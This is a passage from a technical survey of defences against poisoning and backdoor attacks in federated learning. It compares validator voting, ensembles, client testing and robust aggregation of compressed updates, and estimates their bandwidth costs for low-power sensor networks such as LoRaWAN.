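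2. Each validator runs all the models on its own labelled data. For every class y, it computes the share of its examples that belong to y and that the model gets wrong, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to y.
3. It subtracts each model's error rates from those of the model before it. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers for each change of model, which the validator treats as a point in space.
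4. It votes to reject the candidate if the candidate's point is more isolated than the points of recently accepted models were on average.
5. If at least q validators vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and returns to the previous model. The number q is the quorum.

Suppose a validator has 200 images, 20 of them cars. The current model misclassifies two cars, and the candidate misclassifies eight, labelling the six extra cars as birds. Misclassified cars rise from 1% to 4% of all images, and the share of images wrongly labelled as birds rises by three percentage points. If earlier changes were all below half a point, the candidate's changes are unusually large.

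BaFFLe measures isolation with the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. The factor is about 1 for a typical point and higher for an outlier. With 20 accepted models, the validator uses the ten nearest neighbours and compares the candidate's factor with the average factor of the last five accepted models.

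The quorum has to be larger than the number of malicious validators, or they could block every clean model. It also can't exceed the number of honest validators who notice an attack. Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe tolerates three malicious validators out of ten even if half of the honest ones miss the backdoor. But then only three or four of the seven honest validators would vote to reject, fewer than the default quorum of five.

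Heterogeneous data makes this worse. In the earlier example of seven sensors that each record a different fault, a backdoor that affects one fault changes the error rates of only one sensor. A quorum of two or more would not stop it, and a quorum of one would let any malicious sensor block every model.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST

The experiments used 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 3,550 for FEMNIST, with ten training in each round. A single malicious client used model replacement to make the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds on CIFAR-10, and mislabel a whole class on FEMNIST. No validator held any backdoor examples. The next table gives results for a quorum of five when only clients voted. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between clients and server.

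| Accepted models compared | CIFAR-10, clean models rejected | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | FEMNIST, clean models rejected | FEMNIST, attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

With a history of 20 models, the results are excellent, but each of the five runs per setting included only three attacks, and the model had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds. With a history of ten models, the validators missed every attack on FEMNIST, so a server can't save bandwidth just by sending a shorter history.

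Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and adjusted the backdoored model until it looked normal on the attacker's own data. The attacker could not predict how the model would behave on data the attacker had never seen. On CIFAR-10, clients voting alone missed 11% of these attacks in one of the three data splits and none in the other two. Clients and the server voting together missed none in any split.

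### What later methods changed

If BaFFLe finds a backdoor, it rejects the whole round, including the honest updates. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker who poisons every round can therefore stop training. If 10% of clients are malicious and ten train in each round, about 65% of rounds include at least one malicious client.

FLShield, their defence, has validators test several models per round, so that the server can keep the good updates:

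1. The server builds a test model for each client. A quarter of it comes from that client's update and the rest from similar updates. In large fleets, the server can instead group similar updates and average each group.
2. For each class, validators report how much a test model reduces the loss compared with the previous global model.
3. The server estimates any missing figures from the other reports, then discards reports that look abnormal.
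4. It scores each test model by its worst class and keeps the better half. Finally, it clips and averages the original updates behind those models.

The blending makes it hard for a malicious validator to reconstruct a client's training data from its update. Measuring the loss also reveals changes too small to alter a prediction. When the researchers measured accuracy instead, 26% of the malicious test models passed, compared with none when they measured the loss.

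In tests on CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients, FLShield reduced the success rate of a backdoor divided among several clients from 66% to under 2%. FLShield needs to filter the validators' reports, because without filtering, malicious validators reduced the share of correct answers on the attacked class from 83% to 16%.

FLShield does not need a history of accepted models, but it may need as many test models as there are clients in the cohort. With ten clients and 10 MB models, that is 100 MB of new test models every round. The server also discards half of them when nobody is attacking, so many honest sensors would spend hours of airtime on updates that it never uses.

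In *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), validators download individual client models instead of blends. Secure hardware prevents the validator's owner from reading these models. Validators look for changes inside each model as well as in its outputs, and checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average. The method is mainly for organisations such as hospitals, which have powerful computers and fast connections.

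Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 avoid sending models to clients for testing. *SecureFed* (2025) replaces the validators' private data with synthetic data. In *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026), separate groups of clients train competing models, and a blockchain network compares them on public data. *VARS-FL* (2026), which chooses useful clients in the Internet of Things, scores the returned models on a validation set and adds no communication to FedAvg. In *FIDELIS* (2025), each client trains a small detector to find unusual statistics in other clients' gradients. Validators in *PoCQ* (2026) compare updates geometrically, as Krum does, instead of testing them on local data. These methods save downloads, but most give up BaFFLe's main advantage, private test data that the attacker could not see.

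*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a defence for networks without a central server. Each device uses its own data to try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from a neighbour's model, then compares the result with other neighbours' results. Real triggers look similar across devices, while false alarms look random. ARGUS reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7%, but each device has to receive every neighbour's model in every round.

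### What a validator has to download

BaFFLe as tested makes four assumptions about a validator's connection:

1. A selected client can download the current model within the round.
2. It can also download the last 20 accepted models.
3. It returns soon enough to reuse models that it downloaded earlier.
4. Enough of the selected clients answer.

The models in the experiments were about 10 MB each, so the history came to about 200 MB per selected client. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB. The next table gives download times for these sizes and for Galal's much smaller model. The LoRaWAN times are for a gateway that uses its full 10% duty cycle for this one download, at either the default Class B rate or the fastest standard rate. All times exclude headers and lost frames.

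| Download | LoRaWAN, 1,760 bit/s | LoRaWAN, 5,470 bit/s | NB-IoT, 250 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galal's model, 114 kB | 1.4 hours | 28 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 20 models of that size, 2.3 MB | 29 hours | 9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| One BaFFLe model, 10 MB | 5.3 days | 1.7 days | 5.3 minutes |
| 20 compressed models, 20 MB | 10.5 days | 3.4 days | 11 minutes |
| 20 full models, 200 MB | 105 days | 34 days | 1.8 hours |

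Over NB-IoT, a validator can download the compressed history in a reasonable time if it is online. Over LoRaWAN, even the current BaFFLe model takes days to download. Galal's model is small enough for an occasional check, except on Class A sensors on The Things Network, which would need 2.8 years to receive 20 copies.

Andreina and colleagues further reduce the data each client has to download by letting it keep what it downloaded earlier. They calculate that a client takes part about twice every 20 rounds, so it already has some of the history when it returns. That rate is correct for CIFAR-10, where the server picks ten of 100 clients per round. On FEMNIST, the server picks ten of 3,550, so a client takes part once every 355 rounds on average.

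By then, all 20 models in its cache are usually out of date. Only 5.5% of FEMNIST clients return within 20 rounds, and the average returning client has to download 19.5 of the 20 models before it can vote, compared with 8.8 for CIFAR-10. A client in the larger fleet still downloads less in total because the server rarely selects it.

### When validators do not answer

Some validators will be offline, so Andreina and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the server could accept a model by default unless q validators reject it, which means a missing reply counts as approval. If there are ten validators, q is five, and each validator has a 40% chance of replying, fewer than five will reply in about 63% of rounds. The server cannot reject the model in those rounds, even if every validator is honest and would have noticed the backdoor.

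The server could instead reject by default and require six approvals, the number a model needs under BaFFLe when all validators reply. The next table shows how often each rule fails for lack of replies, assuming validators go offline independently.

| Chance that a validator replies | Accepting by default: no model can be rejected | Rejecting by default: no model can be accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% of rounds | 0.2% of rounds |
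| 70% | 5% | 15% |
| 40% | 63% | 83% |
| 10% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Rejecting by default keeps the poisoned model out, but at a 40% reply rate the server also discards at least five of every six clean models, along with updates that may have taken clients hours to send. Malicious validators can make this worse by staying silent. Rejecting by default makes sense when the network's model already works, because a missed improvement does less harm than a backdoor, but it could prevent a model that has only begun training from making any progress.

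The table overstates how well accepting by default works, because honest validators don't notice every backdoor. If only half of them notice a backdoor, and 40% reply, the server gets five votes to reject in 3% of rounds. Validators also tend to be absent at the same time, for example when a gateway fails, and an attacker can wait for this to happen.

Asking more clients makes it more likely that enough will reply, but it also makes a fixed quorum easier to abuse. With 21 validators, at least five reply in 96% of rounds. However, if 10% of the fleet is malicious, the chance that five or more validators are malicious, and can block a clean model, rises from 0.2% to 5%. The server could raise the quorum, but it would then need more replies.

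The server could instead count only the replies that arrive, but this also favours an attacker whose devices stay online. If only 40% of honest validators reply, an attacker with 10% of the fleet, all of it online, casts 22% of the votes on average. FLShield's estimates for missing reports have a similar weakness. Kabir and colleagues found that even simple averages worked well in place of missing reports, but they removed reports at random. In a real deployment, all the sensors with data on one fault may be offline at once.

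ARGUS also counts a neighbour's failure to respond as approval, since a device rejects a model only if enough neighbours confirm the trigger. Biswas and colleagues assume that each device has enough honest neighbours and that training proceeds in synchronous rounds.

### Ensembles of global models

A server does not need validators if it trains several global models on different groups of clients and has the models vote on each prediction. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) proposed this with randomly drawn, overlapping groups. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added a version that assigns each client to exactly one group by hashing its user ID.

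A malicious client in that version can corrupt only one model. In the worst case, the corrupted model takes its vote from the correct answer and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If n_y models vote for the winner and n_z for the runner-up, the prediction therefore stays the same with up to

m = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t) / 2⌋

malicious clients, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The guarantee covers every possible attack, unlike the certificate based on noise, and needs no replies from validators. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, 100 of them malicious, Cao, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee the correct answer for 81% of the MNIST test images.

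They point out that training need not use more of a client's resources than training a single model, because each client works on only one of the models. On a shared radio channel, however, the gateway has to broadcast all of them. To tolerate 24 malicious sensors among 240, the server needs at least 48 groups, even for inputs on which all the models agree. Broadcasting 48 models of Galal's size takes 69 hours, compared with 1.4 hours for one. A sensor that makes its own predictions also needs all 48 models.

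Each of these groups has only five sensors. If a single sensor has recorded a rare fault, only one model is trained on it, and the other 47 outvote that model. The ensemble loses the same information as the median does, for much the same reason.

### Sending each client a test

*RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RECESS, which tests the clients instead of the model. Like Kardam, it relies on small changes in what an honest client receives producing only small changes in its response. A malicious client that calculates its update from other clients' updates should respond more erratically.

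1. In a test round, the server takes each client's previous update, scales it to length 1 and turns it slightly. It sends the result back as if it were the combined update.
2. The client applies it, trains and returns a new update, g.
3. The server computes S, the cosine of the angle between the test and g. The client's abnormality is −S‖g‖ if S is negative and −S/‖g‖ otherwise.
4. It lowers the client's trust score by a tenth of the abnormality. Scores start at 1, and the server excludes a client whose score reaches zero. Good behaviour raises a score only after about ten rounds.

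In normal rounds, RECESS weights each client in proportion to the exponential of its trust score. On CIFAR-10, RECESS reached 65.5% accuracy without an attack. Under an attack tailored to the aggregation rule, it reached 60.4%, compared with 46.4% for FLTrust. With strongly heterogeneous data and a different attack, RECESS reached 60.2% and FLDetector 35.4%.

With RECESS alone, a backdoor planted through an enlarged update succeeded every time. Replacing the weighted average with the median reduced the success rate to zero.

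Yan and colleagues consider ten test rounds enough in most cases, and a negligible addition to 500 to 1,500 rounds of training. But an attacker who knows about RECESS can try to recognise the tests and behave well until they are over. With ten test rounds on FEMNIST, such an attacker reduced accuracy to 34.6%. Accuracy rose to 78.2% with 100 test rounds and 80.1% with 200.

Every client gets a different test, so the server cannot broadcast the tests. With a model of Galal's size and the default Class B allowance, testing 240 sensors once takes 14 days, and testing them 200 times takes nearly eight years. If the server broadcasts ordinary updates but sends tests individually, malicious clients can also tell when they are being tested. Sending only the difference from the client's previous update would save airtime, but would again reveal the test.

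Yan and colleagues argue that an attacker has little time to earn trust because real clients often take part only once. For the same reason, the server cannot test a client ten times.

### Sending only what has changed

The download times above assume that the server sends complete models. Successive models differ little, so it can send compressed differences instead. In the bridge simulation, each difference was about 5 kB, compared with 8,420 kB for a complete model. A client that has the oldest of the 20 models can rebuild the rest from about 100 kB of differences, which take 1.3 hours to download at the default Class B rate. Bandwidth is therefore a much weaker objection to BaFFLe for clients that are nearly up to date.

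A client that has been away longer first has to catch up. In *Robust and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning from Non-IID Data* (2019), the server stores separate sums of the last one, two, three or more updates, and the client downloads the sum that covers the rounds it missed. The download grows roughly in proportion to the number of missed rounds. In *Bidirectional compression in heterogeneous settings for distributed or federated learning* (2020), the server sends the missed updates one after another, or the full model if that is smaller. For the bridge model, the full model becomes smaller after about 1,700 missed rounds. A sensor that has missed 355 rounds needs at most 1.8 MB, which takes 22 hours to broadcast, compared with more than four days for the full model.

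Compressing the download reduces accuracy, by at most 3% in the experiments of *Robust and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning from Non-IID Data*. If validators vote to reject a model, every client that has already applied the difference must undo it, and a client that misses the result will apply later differences to the wrong model. Each message therefore needs a version number, and clients must keep the last accepted model until they know the result.

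Some methods make the differences even smaller. In *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), the server describes each change to the model with a few numbers, one for each of several random directions that the clients already know. At ten numbers per round, 355 missed rounds would take up 14 kB. The client still needs an earlier model to start from and has to recalculate every missed step. *Soft-Label Caching and Sharpening for Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (2025) applies the same idea to clients that exchange predictions instead of parameters. Returning clients get a "catch-up package", so the others don't have to download the extra data.

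### Broadcasts, gateways and checks at the server

All validators in BaFFLe need the same history, so one broadcast can serve all that are listening. Clients could also receive every broadcast, even when the server has not selected them, so that they already have the history when it does. This uses battery power instead of airtime, and it does not help a sensor that is asleep or out of range.

A gateway could store recent models and resend them to returning sensors. That would reduce traffic between the gateway and the server, but the models would still have to cross the slow radio link to the sensor. A gateway on a vehicle would help more if it passed close enough to the sensors to use a faster link such as Wi-Fi. The server should sign the stored models so that a compromised gateway cannot alter them undetected.

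The server can also check the model itself, so clients don't have to download it for checking and the server doesn't have to rely on their replies. In the BaFFLe experiments with a history of 20 accepted models, a server that held between 1% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 data caught every non-adaptive attack, but it also rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. It missed a third of the adaptive attacks in two of the three data splits.

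The server could get its test data from the sensors. A hundred CIFAR-10 images take up 307 kB uncompressed. Uploading them once from a LoRaWAN sensor takes about 12.5 hours at the fastest standard rate and a 1% duty cycle. Downloading even one of BaFFLe's 10 MB models to test would take far longer. Vibration readings raise few privacy concerns, but malicious sensors could upload mislabelled examples, so the owner would have to check the labels, though a hundred readings are much easier for people to inspect than millions of parameters.

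## Robust aggregation of compressed updates

A client on a slow radio link has to compress its updates. The bridge sensors, for example, reduced theirs from 8,420 kB to about 5 kB. Most robust aggregation rules expect full updates, and some stop working on compressed ones. Bandaru and colleagues avoided this problem because their server takes a plain average of the updates that arrive, but this leaves the bridge model open to poisoning.

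### Ways to compress an update

With sparsification, a client sends only some of an update's entries, either the k largest (top-k) or k chosen at random. Keeping 0.1% of the entries makes an update about 500 times smaller, rather than 1,000, because the client also has to send each entry's position. Quantisation stores each entry in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to eight makes the update four times smaller. A sign-only update uses one bit per entry to record whether each parameter should go up or down, which makes it 32 times smaller.

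Top-k and sign-only compression systematically distort an update. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) points out that these distortions can build up over many rounds, and that error feedback limits the damage. In error feedback, the client stores what it left out and adds it to its next update. Suppose a client computes (1, 0.4) in every round and sends only the larger entry. Without error feedback, the second parameter never changes. If the client uses error feedback, the second entry grows to 0.8 in the second round and 1.2 in the third, when it becomes the larger entry and is sent.

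### Why the median stalls on sparse updates

Suppose seven clients each send 0.1% of the entries in an update (2,106 of about 2.1 million) for a model the size of the bridge model. The server treats missing entries as zero and takes the coordinate-wise median. For any parameter, the median is zero unless at least four clients send that entry with the same sign. This happens more often when the clients' choices overlap more. In the next table, each client picks its 2,106 entries at random from a common pool.

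| Size of the common pool | Entries that the average can change | Entries that the median can change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,106 | 2,106 | 2,106 |
| 4,212 | 4,179 | 2,106 |
| 21,060 | about 11,000 | 57 |
| All 2.1 million | about 14,700 | almost none |

The median therefore works if honest clients mostly choose the same parameters, but learning nearly stops if they do not. Each bridge sensor held a single class of signals, so their choices probably overlap less than those of clients with similar data.

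Krum fails differently, by favouring the shortest update when updates have no entries in common. The squared distance between two such updates is the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose six honest clients send updates of length 1 that don't overlap, and a malicious seventh client sends only zeros. With f = 1, the malicious update scores 4 and each honest one scores 7, so Krum selects the zeros and the model doesn't change.

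Methods published after *FRL* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) combine top-k with robust rules by changing what the server compares. *FRL*'s claim that top-k is incompatible with existing robust rules is therefore too strong, and the paper tests top-k only with plain averaging.

### How compression gives attackers room to hide

Compression also makes honest updates differ more from one another, even when the clients hold the same data. With random sparsification, the server multiplies the entries it receives by d/k, where d is the number of parameters, so that the result is correct on average. The expected squared error for an update g is then

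(d/k − 1) × ‖g‖²

Suppose every honest client computes the update (1, 1, 1, 1) and sends one entry at random, which the server multiplies by 4. The server reconstructs (4, 0, 0, 0) for one client and (0, 0, 4, 0) for another. Each reconstruction has a squared error of 12, three times the squared length of the original update. Before compression, the honest updates were identical, so a robust rule had to return exactly that update. After compression, their spread is about 12, and a rule with a robustness coefficient of 0.5 may have a squared error of 6, which is enough for the result to point the wrong way. If clients send only 0.1% of the entries, the squared error of each reconstruction rises from 3 to 999 times the squared length of the original update.

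### Sending the same entries

Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, remove this extra spread by having all clients send the same entries. Their method, RoSDHB, works as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the global model and chooses k positions at random. Clients can work out the positions from a shared random seed, so nobody has to transmit them.
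2. Each client computes its gradient and sends the entries at those positions.
3. The server multiplies them by d/k, fills in zeros elsewhere, and adds the result to a running average for that client.
4. It applies a robust rule to the running averages and updates the model.

In the four-entry example, all honest clients now send the same entry, so their reconstructions are identical again. Over several rounds, the running averages smooth out the effect of choosing positions at random.

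After T rounds, the expected squared gradient is at most proportional to

(d/k) / (T(1 − κB²)) + κG² / (1 − κB²)

Here κ is the rule's robustness coefficient, and G and B bound how much honest clients' gradients differ. The first term implies that clients sending a tenth of the entries may need ten times as many rounds, which would save no traffic overall. In some of the experiments, though, the smaller messages fully made up for the extra rounds. The proof assumes that every client takes part in every round and uses all its data for each gradient.

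The tests of RoSDHB used ten honest clients and the trimmed mean. With one or three malicious clients and at most 10% of the entries sent, its accuracy on MNIST was over 92.5%, compared with about 88.5% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method. With strongly heterogeneous data, RoSDHB reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%. RoSDHB compresses only the uplink, so every client must still download the full model in each round.

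### Sending changes in the gradient

Another way to limit compression noise is to compress a vector with a smaller norm, since the error grows with the norm. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) introduces Byz-VR-MARINA, which compresses the change in a client's gradient from one model to the next. This change shrinks as the model converges, as in the method of Malinovsky and colleagues.

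1. The server broadcasts its current gradient estimate, g, and all clients use it to update their copies of the model.
2. With a small probability p, every client sends its full gradient without compression.
3. Otherwise, each client computes gradients at the new and old models on the same examples, and sends the compressed difference. The server adds g to each difference.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the results to obtain the next g.

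For random sparsification, Gorbunov and colleagues set p to k/d or less, so that full gradients at most double the average upload. If clients keep 0.1% of the entries, they send a full gradient about once in 1,000 rounds. For the bridge model, uploading a full gradient takes 14 days.

The guarantee also suffers from a small p. However long training runs, the bound on the expected squared gradient does not fall below

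24cδζ² / p

where δ is the malicious share, ζ² limits how much honest gradients differ, and c depends on the robust rule. With p at 1/1,000, this floor is 1,000 times as high as with p = 1. If all honest clients have the same data, ζ is zero and the floor disappears. The main experiment tested this favourable case, with four honest clients and one malicious one that all had the whole dataset. Byz-VR-MARINA approached the exact solution of a simple classification problem at a steady exponential rate while sending 10% of the entries in compressed rounds, and none of the methods it was compared with did so.

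Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, removed the factor 1/p. Their server adds each compressed difference to its previous estimate for that client, instead of to the shared g, which malicious clients have already influenced. Their Byz-DASHA-PAGE also needs no uncompressed rounds after the start. With 16 clients, three of them malicious, both changes made training faster and errors smaller than with the original method.

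Their Byz-EF21 adds a form of error feedback, which makes top-k compression possible. The server and each client both keep a full-length estimate of that client's gradient. In each round, the client computes its gradient, subtracts the estimate, and sends the largest entries of the difference. Both sides add these to the estimate. If the gradient stays at (1, 0.4) and the estimate starts at zero, sending one entry per round makes the estimate exact after two rounds. The median no longer stalls, because the server applies it to the full-length estimates rather than the sparse messages.

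The proof for Byz-EF21 starts from exact estimates, so each client has to upload one full gradient first. If the estimates started at zero, a client sending 0.1% of the entries would need at least 1,000 rounds to send each entry once. At the roughly 22 hours per round calculated earlier for the bridge, that would take 2.5 years. If a message is lost, the client's copy of its estimate no longer matches the server's, and later messages do not correct the difference. The client should therefore wait for a confirmation before changing its copy, and each confirmation uses downlink airtime.

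Byz-EF21 sends the full model on the downlink, but its variant Byz-EF21-BC compresses the download in the same way as the upload. The bound on the number of rounds then grows with the product of the two compression factors. Keeping 0.1% in both directions could in theory require a million times as many rounds. Clients also have to receive every broadcast, because each contains only changes to the model.

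Both methods require clients to use all their data for every gradient. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) removes this requirement with Byz-DM21. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and a second running average of the first, which reduces random variation. It then sends the compressed difference between the second average and the server's estimate of it. With Byz-DM21, halving the target for the gradient's length can take 16 times as many rounds. This falls to eight times with Byz-VR-DM21, a variant that computes each gradient at both the new and the old model.

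Li and colleagues tested both versions with 20 clients, eight of them malicious, and top-k compression that kept 10% of the entries. Under four kinds of attack, training loss fell faster than with Byz-VR-MARINA. The task was again a simple classification problem. Byz-DM21 compresses only the uplink and, like all the methods that send changes, requires a message from every client in every round.

### Voting on signs

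*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method in which each client sends only the sign of each entry in its update. The server counts the signs and broadcasts the majority for each parameter, and all clients move that parameter by the same small step. Uploads and downloads each take one bit per parameter. For a model the size of Galal's, this is 3.6 kB. At LoRaWAN's fastest standard rate and a 1% duty cycle, a client can send that in about nine minutes, compared with 4.6 hours for an uncompressed update. A client that has missed more than 32 rounds would download less data by fetching the full model than by fetching the votes it missed.

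The majority vote can move a parameter in the opposite direction from the average. If three honest clients compute 5, −1 and −1 for a parameter, the average is +1, but the majority votes to move the parameter down. The client with 5 might be the only sensor that has recorded a rare fault. In the earlier example of seven sensors, the six that have not recorded a given fault would vote on that fault's parameter according to tiny random variations in their own data.

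Bernstein and colleagues proved that majority voting works with any malicious share below one half, under three main conditions:

- The random variation in gradients is symmetrical and has a single peak, which is often nearly true when clients draw from the same data but not when each records a different fault.
- Malicious clients may reverse, randomise or rescale their own gradients, but have to decide how before they compute them. The proof does not cover attackers who look at the honest votes first.
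- The number of examples per update equals the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, each client needs 1,000 examples per update, and the smallest bridge client had only 527 in total.

In a data centre, the method trained an image classifier in 25% less time than standard training, with slightly lower accuracy on new images. In poisoning experiments by Mozaffari and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 data divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 39.7% when 10% of clients were malicious, and to 10%, no better than guessing, when 20% were.

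Signs can also help a server filter full updates. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents SignGuard, which groups updates by their shares of positive, negative and zero entries and keeps the largest group. The A Little Is Enough attack shifts every entry in the same direction, turning many positive entries negative and changing these shares. A server could also run this test on sign-only updates, but an attacker who reverses the signs of equal numbers of positive and negative entries would pass it.

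### Voting on rankings

Mozaffari and colleagues propose federated rank learning, in which clients start from a large network with random parameters and look for a good smaller network inside it, without changing the parameters.

1. Every client generates the same random network from a seed.
2. It uses its own data to rank the connections in each layer by how useful they are, and sends the ranking.
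3. The server adds up each connection's positions in all the rankings and sorts the totals to produce a global ranking.
4. The model consists of the top half of the connections, and the global ranking is the starting point for the next round.

Suppose a layer has four connections, a to d, and each client ranks them from 1 (least useful) to 4 (most useful). Two honest clients send (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 4, 3), and a malicious client sends (4, 3, 2, 1). The totals are 7, 6, 9 and 8, so the server keeps c and d, as it would have without the attacker. An attacker can't gain influence by sending larger numbers, because every valid ranking contains the same numbers.

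On CIFAR-10, rank learning reached 85.3% accuracy without an attack, 79.0% with 10% malicious clients and 69.5% with 20%. With full updates and 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean reached 56.3% and Multi-Krum 58.8%. Mozaffari and colleagues derived a bound on the damage that does not require the server to know how many clients are malicious. Their method is meant for untargeted attacks, not backdoors.

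*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) evaluates rank learning, which does not protect all connections equally. A few malicious votes can move a connection in or out of the model if its total is close to the cutoff, while a connection near the top is much safer.

Rank learning cuts traffic by only about 35%, from 40.2 MB to 26.2 MB per client, counting both uploads and downloads. A position among 28,450 connections takes 15 bits, so a ranking for a model of Galal's size would be about 53 kB, compared with 114 kB for a full update. Rank learning helps devices that are often offline because only a sample of clients takes part in each round, and a returning client needs just the seed and the latest ranking, however long it has been away.

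### Sending a few numbers per round

Zeroth-order methods reduce an update to a handful of numbers. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, mentioned earlier for its small downloads, belongs to this group. In the basic form:

1. The server and clients generate the same random direction z from a shared seed.
2. Each client measures its loss after moving the model a small distance μ along z, and again after moving it the same distance the other way. It subtracts the second loss from the first, divides the result by 2μ and sends this slope.
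3. The server combines the slopes with a robust rule, such as the median, and broadcasts the result.
4. Everyone moves the model along z by an amount proportional to the combined slope, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Ten directions take 40 bytes on the uplink and 40 on the downlink, and each transmission fits into a single LoRaWAN frame even at the slowest data rate. All clients use the same directions, so the method, like RoSDHB, avoids extra spread between honest clients' updates.

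It even helps the median in the example where seven sensors each record a different fault and the coordinate-wise median made no progress. If z is drawn from a normal distribution, the median of the seven slopes moves each class forward by 1/7 on average, as much as the plain average does. But if six sensors agree and only the seventh records a rare fault, the median is the slope that the six share, so the seventh sensor still has no influence.

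Using one direction per round makes the gradient estimate noisy. Its expected squared length is about d times that of the true gradient, so the steps have to be much smaller. In the worst case, training needs about d times as many rounds, so clients send as much data in total as they would with full updates. An attacker who knows z can also work out which slope would push the model towards a chosen target. The robust rule limits that push in each round, but steady pushes can still add up over many rounds.

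### Whether sparsification hinders poisoning

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) uses sparsification itself as a defence. It argues that attackers and most honest clients want to change different parameters, so a server that changes only a few parameters per round will usually leave the attackers' targets unchanged.

1. Each client clips its update to a set length and sends all of it.
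2. The server averages the updates and adds what it left out in earlier rounds.
3. It applies only the k largest entries of the result and saves the rest for later.

An attacker needs a long update to make an entry large enough for the server to apply, and clipping prevents this by limiting the update's length. A malicious client could skip the clipping, so the server must also check the lengths. In the main test, 100 of 100,000 clients took part in each round, and 2% of all clients were malicious and sent identical updates. The test on the FEMNIST dataset had 35,000 clients, 1,000 of them malicious. The table shows the attack success rates as percentages. The researchers combined every rule with clipping, including Bulyan, which discards updates far from the others.

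| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The protection can reduce accuracy by more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a loss of no more than 1%, but in a test without attackers, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.0% with k at 50,000 and to 79.8% with k at 1,000. Panda and colleagues say they used 1,000 for all the datasets in the table except FEMNIST.

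They also prove a limit on how far an attack can move the final model:

Λ (1 + 2kc)^Λ × (ρ + 2γ)

Λ is the sum of all step sizes, c measures how strongly updates react to changes in the model, ρ bounds the attack in each round, and γ bounds how much of the combined update the server leaves out. Without sparsification, the model's full size d replaces 2k, and γ is zero. For a model with seven million parameters and k = 1,000, 2k is 3,500 times smaller than d. But γ may be large when the server applies only one entry in 7,000, so sparsification doesn't always improve the bound.

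The argument is weaker for backdoors in rarely changed parameters, which Neurotoxin and the rare-word attack described earlier both use. The rare-word attack concentrates its whole update on a few of these parameters, so each entry can be large even after clipping. SparseFed's memory of leftover entries can help such an attack. If the attacker's contribution to an entry is a tenth of what the server needs to apply it, ten such contributions are enough, because honest updates hardly push the other way in these parameters.

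When clients sparsify their updates, honest ones send only their largest entries, so the attacker's value may be the only one the server receives for a rarely changed parameter. A plain average would apply that value. The coordinate-wise median would block it, but for the same reason it would also block a rare fault reported by one honest sensor.

Basic SparseFed compresses only the download, because the server needs full updates to find the largest entries of their average. Panda and colleagues therefore also tested it with FetchSGD, in which clients send sketches, small tables of sums from which the server can estimate the largest entries. SparseFed keeps no record of individual clients, and on FEMNIST each client took part only once. It therefore suits rarely connected devices better than methods that track each client's gradient.

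### Traffic per round

The next table shows how much one client would send and receive per round for a model the size of the bridge model. Sparse methods keep 0.1% of the entries. Each value takes four bytes, and its position takes another four if the client has to send it. The last column gives the upload time at LoRaWAN's fastest standard rate and a 1% duty cycle, ignoring headers and packet loss.

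| Method | Upload | Download | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full updates | 8,420 kB | 8,420 kB | 14 days |
| SparseFed without sketches | 8,420 kB | 17 kB | 14 days |
| Rank learning | about 5,500 kB | about 5,500 kB | 9 days |
| signSGD | 263 kB | 263 kB | 11 hours |
| Byz-VR-MARINA, compressed round | 17 kB | 8,420 kB | 41 minutes |
| Byz-EF21 and Byz-DM21, after the start | 17 kB | 8,420 kB | 41 minutes |
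| Byz-EF21-BC, after the start | 17 kB | 17 kB | 41 minutes |
| RoSDHB | 8 kB | 8,420 kB | 21 minutes |
| Zeroth-order, ten directions | 40 bytes | 40 bytes | 6 seconds |

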